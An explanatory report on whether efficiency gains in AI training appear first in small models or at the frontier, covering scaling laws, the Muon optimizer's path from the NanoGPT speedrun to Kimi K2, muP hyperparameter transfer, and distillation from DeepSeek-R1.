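# Do efficiency gains in small AI models come before or after advances at the frontier?

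## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it by running it over an enormous amount of writing and adjusting the numbers inside it until its predictions improve. Training takes a great deal of arithmetic, which costs money, so developers keep looking for ways to get the same performance with less arithmetic. An efficiency gain is a change that achieves this, whether to the model's design, the quality of the text or the training recipe. These gains seem to have come quickly. One writer in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, personally estimates that the arithmetic needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, though with very wide error bars.

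The question is whether efficiency gains appear first in small, cheap models, first in the most capable systems, or in no fixed order. The answer matters to anyone who forecasts AI. Progress in small models is an early warning of advances at the frontier if small models gain first, but if they gain second, an impressive new small model mostly reflects what the best systems could do last year.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

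Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Researchers usually estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and tokens are the pieces of words it trains on. So training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

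Developers check how well training went by testing the model on text kept out of training. At each point in that text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. The validation loss is the average penalty, so lower is better. A model that always narrowed the next token to 13 equally likely options would have a loss of about 2.58.

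A scaling law is a formula that ties loss to the size of the model and the amount of data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, set out the most widely used form, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is a floor that no model can get below, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to real training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 in one calculation. With those values, the billion-parameter model has a loss of 2.58. Multiplying both parameters and data by ten, which takes a hundred times the compute, lowers the loss to 2.13. Another hundredfold increase in compute lowers it to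 1.91. The second increase reduces the loss by about half as much as the first, which is why methods that save compute are so useful to people training the largest models.

Scaling laws are also why anyone would expect to learn about large models from small ones. You train several small models, fit a curve to their losses, and use it to predict the loss of a model too expensive to train as an experiment. Lourie and colleagues did this with models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, then tested the result at 268 million. Their smallest models train in under an hour on a single graphics processor (GPU).

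But small models are very sensitive to the settings people have to choose for each run, such as how fast the model learns. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. They needed 256 to get an accurate one. Even when the fit is good, small errors compound if you extend it far beyond the data.

### What counts as small, and what counts as the frontier

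A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, defines the frontier as the publicly or commercially available model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a slightly wider definition that includes the models that were state of the art when they were released. Summaries in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* suggest that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the top two ECI scores in November 2026.

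These definitions are based on capability, not size, and they count only models that a company has released. A laboratory may have had a better model running in private for months, so the lag between models' release dates may differ from the lag between the discoveries behind those models.

"Small" is a much looser term. In this report it means far below the frontier of the day in parameters or training compute, but each study sets its own cutoff. Gundlach and colleagues train models of roughly 2 million to 29 million parameters. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests on a model with 165 million. Epoch AI compared the frontier with models that fit on one gaming GPU, which had up to about 33 billion parameters. The largest of these models is some 20,000 times the size of the smallest.

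A model with 4 million parameters is an experiment with no practical use, while one with 32 billion is a product, often carefully tuned by its developer and sometimes trained on the outputs of a larger model. A claim that efficiency gains come first in small models could refer to either kind of small model, and evidence about one is of little use for judging the other.

### The compute-equivalent gain

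To ask where gains come first, we need a way to measure them. The standard measure is the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as an old method with compute C, the gain is f(C).

Suppose the old method needs 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a loss of 2.5, and the new method needs 2 × 10²⁰. The new method needs a quarter of the compute, so the gain is 4. A developer can use the new method to train an equally good model with 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or use the full 8 × 10²⁰ to train a better one. If the gain is still 4 at that larger amount of compute, the old method would need 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP to match the better model.

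The question arises because developers can use the same discovery to build either a small model that matches an earlier large one or a large model that outperforms all earlier models. The arithmetic doesn't determine which appears first.

The efficiency gain may grow or shrink with compute, so Gundlach and colleagues write it as a function of C. A single number describes the gain only if it is the same at every level of compute. Otherwise, a figure from a small experiment holds only for small experiments. In some cases the gain can't be given as a number, because one method stops improving and no amount of compute will bring it up to the other.

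Most single gains are modest. Gundlach and colleagues got a gain of 1.87 on a 3.6-million-parameter model by moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, from after each block of calculation to before it. Josephson's team combined three well-known techniques on their 165-million-parameter model and got a gain of about 3.5. In a passage that Josephson quotes, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that frontier companies often find gains of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10.

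Multiplying such figures together can overstate the combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern network and replaced four of its components with older ones at the same time. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a difference of 3.55, but the measured difference was 1.33. They guess that the parts of a design suit one another, so replacing only one does more damage than its age would explain.

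All these figures are based on loss, which is easy to measure. But people want models to write working code or answer medical questions, and an improvement in loss may not improve performance on such tasks proportionally.

### Three questions in one

"Do small models come first?" sounds like a single question. It is at least three:

- (a) Do developers prove a technique in small models before they use it in large ones?
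- (b) Does a capability appear in large models before small ones have it?
- (c) When progress in small models speeds up or slows down, does progress at the frontier do the same some time later?

Question (a) is about techniques, and you can answer it case by case from the historical record. Layer normalization, one form of the normalization step above, sped up the much smaller networks of 2016, and developers still use it. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, became important as models grew. Josephson reports that its benefits were hard to see in 2019 because researchers tried it mostly on small models, which don't run short of memory.

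Question (b) is about what models can do, so you answer it by comparing test scores and their dates. OpenAI's o1 scored 75 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0 32B, an LG model that fits on a gaming GPU, scored 74 in July 2025, a little over seven months later. Across several tests, Epoch AI found that models that fit on a gaming GPU usually lag the frontier by 6 to 12 months. It said the lag may be somewhat longer in real use, since developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

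The answers to (a) and (b) can both be yes. For example, a laboratory might test a new training recipe on a 50-million-parameter model in January and find that it works. In June it uses the recipe in a huge model, which becomes the first to pass a difficult physics exam. The following March, another company releases a 10-billion-parameter model that also passes. The small models came first in using the recipe but second in passing the exam. Two people could therefore disagree about whether small models lead and both be right, if one is thinking of the recipe and the other of the exam.

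Question (c), about changes of pace, is the one a forecaster most wants answered, and answering the other two doesn't settle it. At the frontier, for example, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before they answer) came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training, according to Epoch AI. To answer (c), you would need to know whether progress in small models sped up before or after that date, and whether the same order held at other turning points, since one case would prove very little.

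### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

The word "progress" is similarly ambiguous. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the rise in the best available capability that comes from better methods rather than more compute.

You can measure catch-up progress directly from each model's release date, test score and estimated training compute. If the first model to reach a certain score took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and another reaches it a year later with 10²⁴, the compute required has fallen tenfold in a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) does essentially this, drawing a line through the models that reached each level with the least compute so far. The estimates are noisy, and published rates run from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, but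 they measure a fall in compute that actually happened.

Frontier progress is harder to measure, because this year's best model differs from the best model of two years ago in both methods and compute. To separate the two effects, you would need to know how well the old methods would have worked with the new compute. The same essay in Epoch AI's newsletter notes, for example, that existing data can't show what would have happened if OpenAI's leading 2023 model, GPT-4, had been scaled up ten times with the techniques of its day, so researchers have to estimate such results by modeling them.

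Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, relate the test scores of 809 models to their training compute, release period and developer. They conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, while better methods matter much more below it. This result depends on their assumption that a tenfold increase in compute raises the (transformed) score by the same amount for every model, whatever its size or date. If newer methods make better use of large amounts of compute, some of the performance attributed to compute is due to those methods.

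There are two reasons not to treat the measurable kind of progress as a stand-in for the other. The first is that catch-up assumes an order. It is measured from when some model reaches a level until a cheaper one does, so a study of catch-up can measure how long cheaper models take to follow but could never show that they lead.

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, called its teacher. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities for 3 per cent of its training compute. Studies normally count only the small model's compute and not its teacher's, so distillation shows up as a large efficiency gain. But it doesn't raise the best capability anyone has reached, because the teacher has to exist first. Catch-up could therefore be rapid for a while even if the frontier didn't advance.

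### What researchers have measured, and how they disagree

Existing studies address parts of the question. Gundlach and colleagues compare techniques across model sizes, which bears on (a). Epoch AI measures the lag between frontier models and models small enough to run at home, which bears on (b). Mertens and colleagues compare efficiency at the frontier with efficiency below it, but they don't examine which improves first. Few studies test (c) directly. A direct test would track small models and frontier models separately over several years and check whether changes in one trend come before changes in the other.

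There are three main views on which comes first. Some hold that gains come first in small models, because developers find and prove them in cheap experiments before risking them on an expensive training run. Others hold that advances come first at the frontier and reach small models later, largely through distillation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mostly explains the falling cost of running a model at a given level of ability this way. Others, including Josephson, think the order depends on scale, because some gains work in models of every size and others help only with a great deal of compute.

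## The view that small models lead

On the first view, developers try many ideas in small models and then use the ones that work in larger models. Developers imply this view by how they work more often than they state it. Keller Jordan, who founded a contest in training small models quickly, comes close to stating it. He has said that he sees no relationship between good-looking results in a paper on a new training method and whether the method works, and that he trusts only the contest.

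### Why developers start small

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a model with at most about 124 million parameters in the shortest time. They use eight H100s, a type of data-centre GPU, and train until the model reaches a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text. The baseline, a 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, took 45 minutes to train. By January 2025 the record was about 3 minutes. At a 2024 rental price of about $3.44 an hour for each GPU, a 3-minute run costs about $1.40.

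*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) reports that a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek took 2.788 million GPU-hours to train. The same GPU time would cover about seven million of the 3-minute runs. Developers can therefore test many ideas on small models even if most of them fail, but they can barely risk one failed run on a model as large as DeepSeek's.

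Small training runs are only useful if developers can learn something about large ones from them. Scaling laws partly make this possible, since a developer can fit one curve to the old method and another to the new one, then compare them at a larger size. But this relies on the large model being trained with good settings, and finding those by trial and error at full size takes a great deal of computing. Essential AI give the example of one of their models, which has 3.7 billion parameters and took 100 hours to train on 128 chips. Trying every combination of eight values for each of two settings would take 64 such runs, or nearly 820,000 chip-hours. That is almost 30 per cent of the chip-hours used to train the DeepSeek model, for a model a tiny fraction of its size.

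### Carrying settings up from a small model

Hyperparameter transfer is the way round this. Hyperparameters are the settings people choose before a run, and the most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each parameter moves at each step. Normally the best learning rate for a small model is wrong for a large one. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to correct for this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), using a method called the maximal update parameterization, or muP. It works like this:

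1. Build a narrow copy of the model you want, with fewer numbers in each layer. This is the proxy.
2. Write the learning rate and the spread of the random starting weights as formulas that depend on width. In the hidden layers, which make up most of the network, muP divides both the learning rate and the variance of the starting weights by the number of inputs to the layer. The first and last layers have their own formulas.
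3. Train the proxy many times with different settings and keep the best.
4. Put the winning settings into the full-size model and let the formulas convert them.

Suppose the proxy's hidden layers have 256 inputs and the full model's have 4,096, 16 times as many. If the proxy trained best with a hidden-layer learning rate of 0.016, the full model should use 0.001. Each output of a layer is a sum over all its inputs, so with 16 times as many terms moving in a coordinated way, the same step changes the output by about 16 times as much. The smaller learning rate cancels this out.

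The conversion is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Essential AI write the result of using setting x at width n as

f(x, 1/n) = f₀(x) + f₁(x)/n + O(1/n²)

Here f₀ is the result at infinite width and the next term is the main error, which halves when the width doubles. A very narrow proxy can therefore point to slightly wrong settings, and so can a search that tries only a few widely spaced values. To correct for this, they propose tuning again at several widths on the way up and adjusting the search range each time. For a final run with compute C and width N, the extra compute grows as C log N, so each doubling of width adds about the same amount.

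muP lets researchers reuse a small model's hyperparameters in a larger one, but it doesn't ensure that a new method's gains will carry over. If a method tested with muP loses its advantage in a large model, poorly chosen hyperparameters are a less likely explanation than they would be without muP.

### What Muon does

The best-documented case of a method spreading from small models to large ones is Muon, an optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters at each step of training. The training program first computes the gradient, which indicates which way each parameter should move to reduce the loss, and how strongly. AdamW, the usual optimizer for large models, then sets the size of each parameter's step separately, based on the recent history of that parameter's gradient.

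Muon handles parameters in groups. Most of a network's parameters are in matrices (rectangular grids of numbers), and the proposed change to a matrix is also a matrix. You can split that change into independent directions, each with a strength. Usually a few directions are much stronger than the rest, so the network learns mostly along those. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths nearly equal.

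It does this with a little repeated arithmetic. After shrinking the whole matrix so that no strength is above 1, it replaces each strength x with

3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

and repeats this five times. Take two directions with strengths of 0.9 and 0.1. After five rounds they are at about 0.68 and 0.71, so a direction that was nine times weaker now counts for as much as the other.

Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) reported in *Muon* that their training method let a model learn over 30 per cent more from the same amount of text and added less than 3 per cent to the running time. In late 2024, the method improved the speedrun record by a factor of 1.35 on a model that is useless for practical work.

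### From the speedrun to a trillion parameters

Jordan and colleagues left open whether Muon would work in models with billions of parameters. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested this in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*. At first it seemed that Muon would not work at that scale, because its gains shrank with larger models and more text. The researchers found two problems.

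The first problem was that some parameters kept growing during long runs. Weight decay, an old technique that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, fixed this. In a test on a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, plain Muon started faster than AdamW but lost ground later, while Muon with weight decay ended with a lower loss than either. Yet ordinary weight decay did more harm than good in the speedrun, so a contest that accepts only what helps small models would have rejected the fix that larger ones needed.

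The second problem was that the size of Muon's adjustments depended on the matrix's shape. The typical adjustment was 1 divided by the square root of the longer side, which gives 1/32 for a side of 1,024 and 1/128 for a side of 16,384. So the biggest matrices, found in the biggest models, learned too slowly. Liu and colleagues rescaled the adjustments so that their typical size was 0.2 for every matrix, about the same as AdamW's.

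With both fixes, Muon matched AdamW with about 52 per cent of the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.9. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* reports a smaller advantage for Muon and its relatives over a well-tuned AdamW, only 30 to 40 per cent, counted in training steps. Moonshot AI then used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are used for each token. Its *Moonlight-A3B* page describes this as the first time Muon was scaled up and dates the paper to 24 February 2025.

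Even then it wasn't clear that Muon would be practical in much larger models. *Dion* (April 2025) considered a 405-billion-parameter training run. In theory Muon would add only 0.5 per cent to the arithmetic, but existing software made many chips repeat the same calculation. Developers speed up training by adding chips and processing more text at each step, but past a certain point the model learns less from each token. In May, Essential AI published tests on models of up to 4 billion parameters in which Muon held up better than AdamW as the amount of text per step grew, an advantage that matters most in big runs.

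Moonshot's next model, Kimi K2, came out in July 2025 with 1.04 trillion parameters. Before training it, the Kimi Team (*Kimi K2*, 2025) tried ordinary Muon on a 53-billion-parameter model and found a new problem. The scores that determine how much one token attends to another rose above 1,000, and scores that high often make training unstable. The team added a safeguard that shrinks the two sets of weights that produce these scores whenever the highest score in one part of the network passes 100. If that score is 200, for example, the safeguard multiplies both sets by about 0.71, which halves the score. Kimi K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in its loss.

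At the end of the same month, the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-4.5. The GLM-4.5 Team (2025) says in *GLM-4.5* that Muon sped up the model's training and tolerated larger batches. NVIDIA reports that GLM-4.5's 744-billion-parameter successor, GLM-5, also used Muon. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes the optimizer as increasingly common for training large models.

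The table shows the size of each step. The compute figures are estimates from the usual formula and count only the parameters used for each token.

| Date | Model | Parameters in use | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Speedrun model | 124 million | varies by entry | about 10¹⁸ |
| February 2025 | Moonlight | 3 billion | 5.7 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| May 2025 | Essential AI's largest test | 3.7 billion | 160 billion | 3.6 × 10²¹ |
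| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |

If "late 2024" means October to December, Muon appeared in Moonlight two to five months after its use in the speedrun, and in Kimi K2 about seven to nine months after. Kimi K2 used about three million times the compute of a speedrun entry. The decision to use Muon in Kimi K2 came sooner, since the seven to nine months run to the model's release and training on 15.5 trillion tokens takes time.

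This is good evidence that a method can start in small models and end up in very large ones, but it is weaker evidence about the frontier. In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked first among open models on a leaderboard based on users' votes, but fifth overall. The four models above it were closed, and outsiders can't check which optimizers their developers used.

Using a method in a huge model also doesn't measure its gain there, because nobody trains a trillion-parameter model twice just to compare optimizers. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond (2026)* compares Muon with AdamW on models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters and finds that Muon does as well or better. But those runs used at most about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a sixtieth of Kimi K2's compute.

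All of this concerns pre-training, when a model learns from large amounts of text. Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from later stages, when models practise on tasks and learn from the results. The evidence that Muon helps in these stages is mixed, according to *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which cites one report of minor gains and several of instability.

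### Choosing a large model's design from small ones

Developers also use small models to choose the architecture of large ones. In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The Kimi Team define sparsity as the total number of experts divided by the number in use. They trained a series of small models with increasing sparsity and the same number of parameters in use, and the loss kept falling.

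From these runs they estimated the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.5. (Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so this one can be lower than the floor of 1.69 in the earlier formula.) A sparsity of 48 cut the compute by a factor of 1.69 compared with a sparsity of 8, by 1.39 compared with 16 and by 1.15 compared with 32. DeepSeek-V3, the model whose design Kimi K2 largely follows, uses 8 of 256 experts, a sparsity of 32. The Kimi Team chose 8 of 384, a sparsity of 48, and went no higher because more experts make the system harder to run. They therefore used small experiments to choose a basic feature of a trillion-parameter model before building it, and expected it to need about 13 per cent less compute than it would at DeepSeek-V3's sparsity.

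Developers usually judge a design in small experiments by its loss, though, which can be misleading. The GLM-4.5 Team gave their model 2.5 times the usual number of attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier tokens matter. The extra heads didn't improve the training loss, but they consistently improved scores on tests such as MMLU, a broad exam. The Kimi Team found that doubling the heads lowered the loss by only 0.5 to 1.2 per cent and decided that this wasn't worth the extra computation needed to run the model. They may well have been right about the computation, but a developer who looked only at loss would have missed the improvement in test scores that the GLM-4.5 Team found.

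### What the speedrun's record shows

Muon is one method and may not be typical. In 2026 Gundlach analysed the speedrun as a whole, using the logs that contestants must publish when they set a record. Nearly all the time saved came from doing less arithmetic. Faster software contributed a speedup of only about 1.1 times.

Gundlach estimates that efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year, close to the 1.58-fold that Gundlach and colleagues had estimated for models of about this size using a different method. But the figure depends heavily on the starting date. Gundlach spreads a total gain of roughly 30-fold over the seven years since GPT-2. Over the two years of the contest, the same gain would be more than fivefold a year.

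Results across model sizes give some support to the view that small models lead. The speedrun has a second track for a model of about 350 million parameters, and most of the progress there came from adopting changes that had already worked in the small track, roughly all at once. Gains were also similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which fits the earlier finding that most single changes help about equally at every size.

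However, the gains were slightly larger at the small end, and Jordan warns that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale. A contestant can win by finding a learning-rate schedule that suits only a 124-million-parameter model. The contest has drawn a lot of this tuning, and Prime Intellect, an AI company, has even set AI agents to work on it. Gundlach suspects that such tuning inflates the result. The speedrun's rate, projected back over 2019 to 2023, implies a 6.77-fold gain, while Gundlach and colleagues measured a 2.85-fold gain in experiments on the methods of those years. The comparison also stops at 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than any model near the frontier.

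### Forgotten failures and hidden successes

People remember Muon because it worked. Liu and colleagues cite ten works on optimizers that showed promise against AdamW, and Muon is one of them. To know how often small-scale gains hold at larger scales, you would need to know what happened to the other nine and to the ideas that never became papers. The speedrun's logs don't help much, because they cover record-setting entries, not failed attempts.

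Muon went from small models to large ones, but that one case doesn't show how often gains found in small models survive in large ones. The rate matters a great deal to a forecaster. A new speedrun record is strong evidence about the next generation of large models if eight in ten such gains survive, but very weak evidence if only one in ten does.

Another difficulty is that a method may have been used before it was published. NVIDIA notes that people have trained networks with Shampoo, an optimizer of Muon's general type, for at least a decade, and Essential AI shows that Shampoo reduces to Muon under some simplifying assumptions. A closed laboratory could have trained a large model with a similar optimizer before the speedrun existed without anyone outside knowing.

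The history of muP shows how this could happen. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) cites *Tensor Programs V* as the work of a team that includes Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor, David Farhi and Nick Ryder, who all worked at OpenAI. OpenAI could therefore have used muP in its own large models before its competitors could read about it.

I don't think secrecy does much to weaken the claim about what happens inside a laboratory. A closed company faces the same prices as everyone else, so it also has good reason to try an idea in a small model first. But secrecy does make it harder for outsiders to predict frontier advances by watching public small models. The seven to nine months between the speedrun and Kimi K2 are the gap between two public events. At the frontier itself, the gap could have been shorter, or large models could have had the method first.

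## The view that frontier models lead and small models follow

The second main view is that new capabilities appear first in the largest and most expensive models, and small models acquire them later by being trained on the large models' outputs. On this view, small models still become more efficient each year, but mostly because there are better models whose outputs they can be trained on. Outsiders can track the order in which capabilities appear more easily than which models get a new method first, because companies publish test scores.

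This fits the record of who invented what. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) credits OpenAI and Google with modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Both companies have far more compute than most of their rivals, and AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. A company with ten times the compute can test ideas at larger scales than its competitors can.

### What the large model supplies

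Ordinary training gives a model one right answer at each point in a text, namely the token that actually came next. In distillation, the developer runs the teacher over the same text and records the probability it gives to every possible next token. The smaller model, called the student, learns to match all of those probabilities. Its penalty at each point is

−Σ p(a) log q(a)

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over every token.

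Suppose the text reads "She poured the coffee into a mug", and the only possible last words are "mug", "cup" and "bowl". The teacher gives them 50, 40 and 10 per cent. One student gives them 80, 10 and 10 per cent, and another matches the teacher. The first student gets a lower penalty than the second in ordinary training (0.22 against 0.69) but a higher one in distillation (1.26 against 0.94). Ordinary training would need many similar sentences, some ending in "cup", to correct the first student's overconfidence. The teacher has already learned from such sentences, so the student can learn the same thing straight away from the teacher's probabilities. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) lists this among several explanations of why distillation works, and researchers haven't settled on one.

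Developers can also have the teacher write new text, called synthetic data, and train the student on it in the ordinary way. The teacher can write out every step of a maths problem for which a web page may give only the answer, and the developer can throw away solutions that end in the wrong answer. This method needs only the teacher's written output, so a company can use it on a rival's closed model. Strictly, distillation means only matching the teacher's probabilities, but people now use the word for both methods.

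### Who pays for the teacher

Each token tells the student more than it would in ordinary training, so the student needs fewer of them. But somebody still has to train and run the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues add up all the costs, which with the usual approximations come to

total compute ≈ 6·Nₛ·Dₛ + 2·Nₜ·Dₛ + 6·Nₜ·Dₜ

Training a student with Nₛ parameters on Dₛ tokens takes 6·Nₛ·Dₛ FLOPs. Running a teacher with Nₜ parameters over the student's text takes 2·Nₜ·Dₛ, and training that teacher on its own Dₜ tokens takes 6·Nₜ·Dₜ.

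Training a student with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If its teacher has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 200 billion tokens, training the teacher takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOP and running it on the student's tokens takes 4 × 10²⁰. The student's own training, the only part that efficiency studies normally count, is about 1 per cent of the total.

Busbridge and colleagues, mostly at Apple, compared distillation with ordinary training, using students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. If a developer has no teacher and wants only one small model, ordinary training gives a lower loss for the same total compute. Distillation is more efficient only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. Even then, the advantage disappears once the student is trained with enough compute, and larger students need more compute to reach that point.

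The view that frontier models lead has an economic basis. A company that already sells a large model can distill small models from it without spending more on training the large one. A company without a large model has little reason to build one just to make a single small model. Distillation therefore tends to follow an advance at the frontier, although the mathematics doesn't require that order.

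### From BERT to DeepSeek-R1

DistilBERT's gain in training efficiency depends on whether we count the compute used to train BERT, its teacher. Training DistilBERT alone took 3 per cent as much compute as training BERT, a 33-fold reduction. Anyone starting from nothing would have had to train both models, using 3 per cent more compute than BERT alone. DistilBERT was also just 40 per cent smaller than BERT, so running it took only somewhat less compute.

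DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, is a more recent teacher. DeepSeek trained several versions of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. By the usual formula, one pass over that much text takes a 32-billion-parameter model about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that R1 itself took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 5,000 times as much. This comparison makes distillation look more efficient than it is, because the Qwen models had already used a lot of compute in their own training.

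The table gives scores on AIME and MATH, two tests of competition mathematics, and on GPQA Diamond. R1 is a mixture of experts and has many more parameters in total than the table shows.

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
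| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How close the small models come to R1 depends on the test. The smallest scores 86 per cent as high as R1 on MATH but less than half as high on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would score about 25. The result also depends on who does the testing. The 14-billion-parameter model scores 59 on GPQA Diamond in this dataset but 48 in another of Epoch AI's datasets, which relies mostly on independent tests.

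The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 is a clear example of a small model following the frontier. An ordinary version of Qwen2.5 that size scored 47 on GPQA Diamond in September 2024, the same month OpenAI's o1-mini scored 62. The distilled model matched o1-mini's score in January 2025, a little over four months later.

The saving looks smaller across a broad range of abilities. Epoch AI's newsletter estimates that it is several-fold, based on patchy evidence. For example, users preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, and the mini model may have several times fewer parameters. But OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

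### Models that fit on a gaming GPU

A few examples can't establish a typical lag. Epoch AI's comparison of frontier models with open models that fit on a gaming GPU covers many more examples, with data up to August 2025.

Epoch AI based its size limits on each card's memory, allowing 28 billion parameters for NVIDIA's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090. Parameters shrunk to about 4 bits average 0.54 bytes each, so 27 billion of them take up 13.6 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte). The model's working record of the text takes another 6.6 GiB and other software about 2, which nearly fills the 22.4 GiB on the RTX 4090.

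Within those limits, the researchers used two public rankings to find the best open models of each period. They then fitted one straight line to the small models' scores and another to the frontier models' scores, and measured the average distance between the lines.

| Measure | What it covers | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | hard science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
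| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a combined score that includes both tests above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | users' votes between models | 12.4 months |

The index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so the three lags of about seven months are closer to one finding than to three. The lag in users' votes is much longer. This would make sense if developers tune small models for particular tests, as Epoch AI warns, because they can't prepare for every question a user might ask.

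The average also doesn't show that the gap narrowed over time. Small models gained about 125 points a year in ratings based on users' votes, while frontier models gained about 80. The best small model in the data was 169 points behind the frontier in November 2023 and 79 points behind in August 2025.

The lag may be longer for people who run these models at home. Epoch AI allowed for about 8,000 tokens of text, but a reasoning model's answers can average 20,000, which increases the working record to about 15 GiB. On the RTX 5090, that would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters. EXAONE 4.0 32B, which had the best small-model score on GPQA Diamond, would no longer fit unless the user shrank the record.

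Distillation is only one of the causes Epoch AI gives for the short lag. Developers of open models also increased their compute about as fast as the closed companies did, and gaming GPUs got more memory. The extra memory raised the limit on model size from 28 to 40 billion parameters, which would have improved the best "small" model even without any efficiency gains.

Figures for 2026 cover open models of any size. Since January, the best open models have been an average of four months behind the best closed models on the ECI, according to Epoch AI. Open models may catch up on test scores before they catch up on usefulness. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they consider two recent open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding tasks that generate revenue for Anthropic.

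One case in the gaming GPU data seems to contradict this view. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 77 on GPQA Diamond in January 2025, two points above o1 and higher than any earlier model in the data. The full o3 came out in April and scored 83. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, but o3-mini is presumably much smaller than o3, so the small model was released first. Release dates don't show which model was developed first, though, and OpenAI may well have distilled o3-mini from an unreleased version of o3, in which case the large model still led.

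### Does distillation explain falling costs?

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model at a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. The estimate uses only open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and excludes savings from cheaper hardware.

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts the figure and argues that distillation is the main reason for it. As the best models improve, so do the small models distilled from them, which then reach levels of quality that used to require a bigger model. Byrnes says he wrote the post quickly and is not an expert. If he is right, the cost of a given capability could keep falling threefold a year even if nobody was getting much better at building small models.

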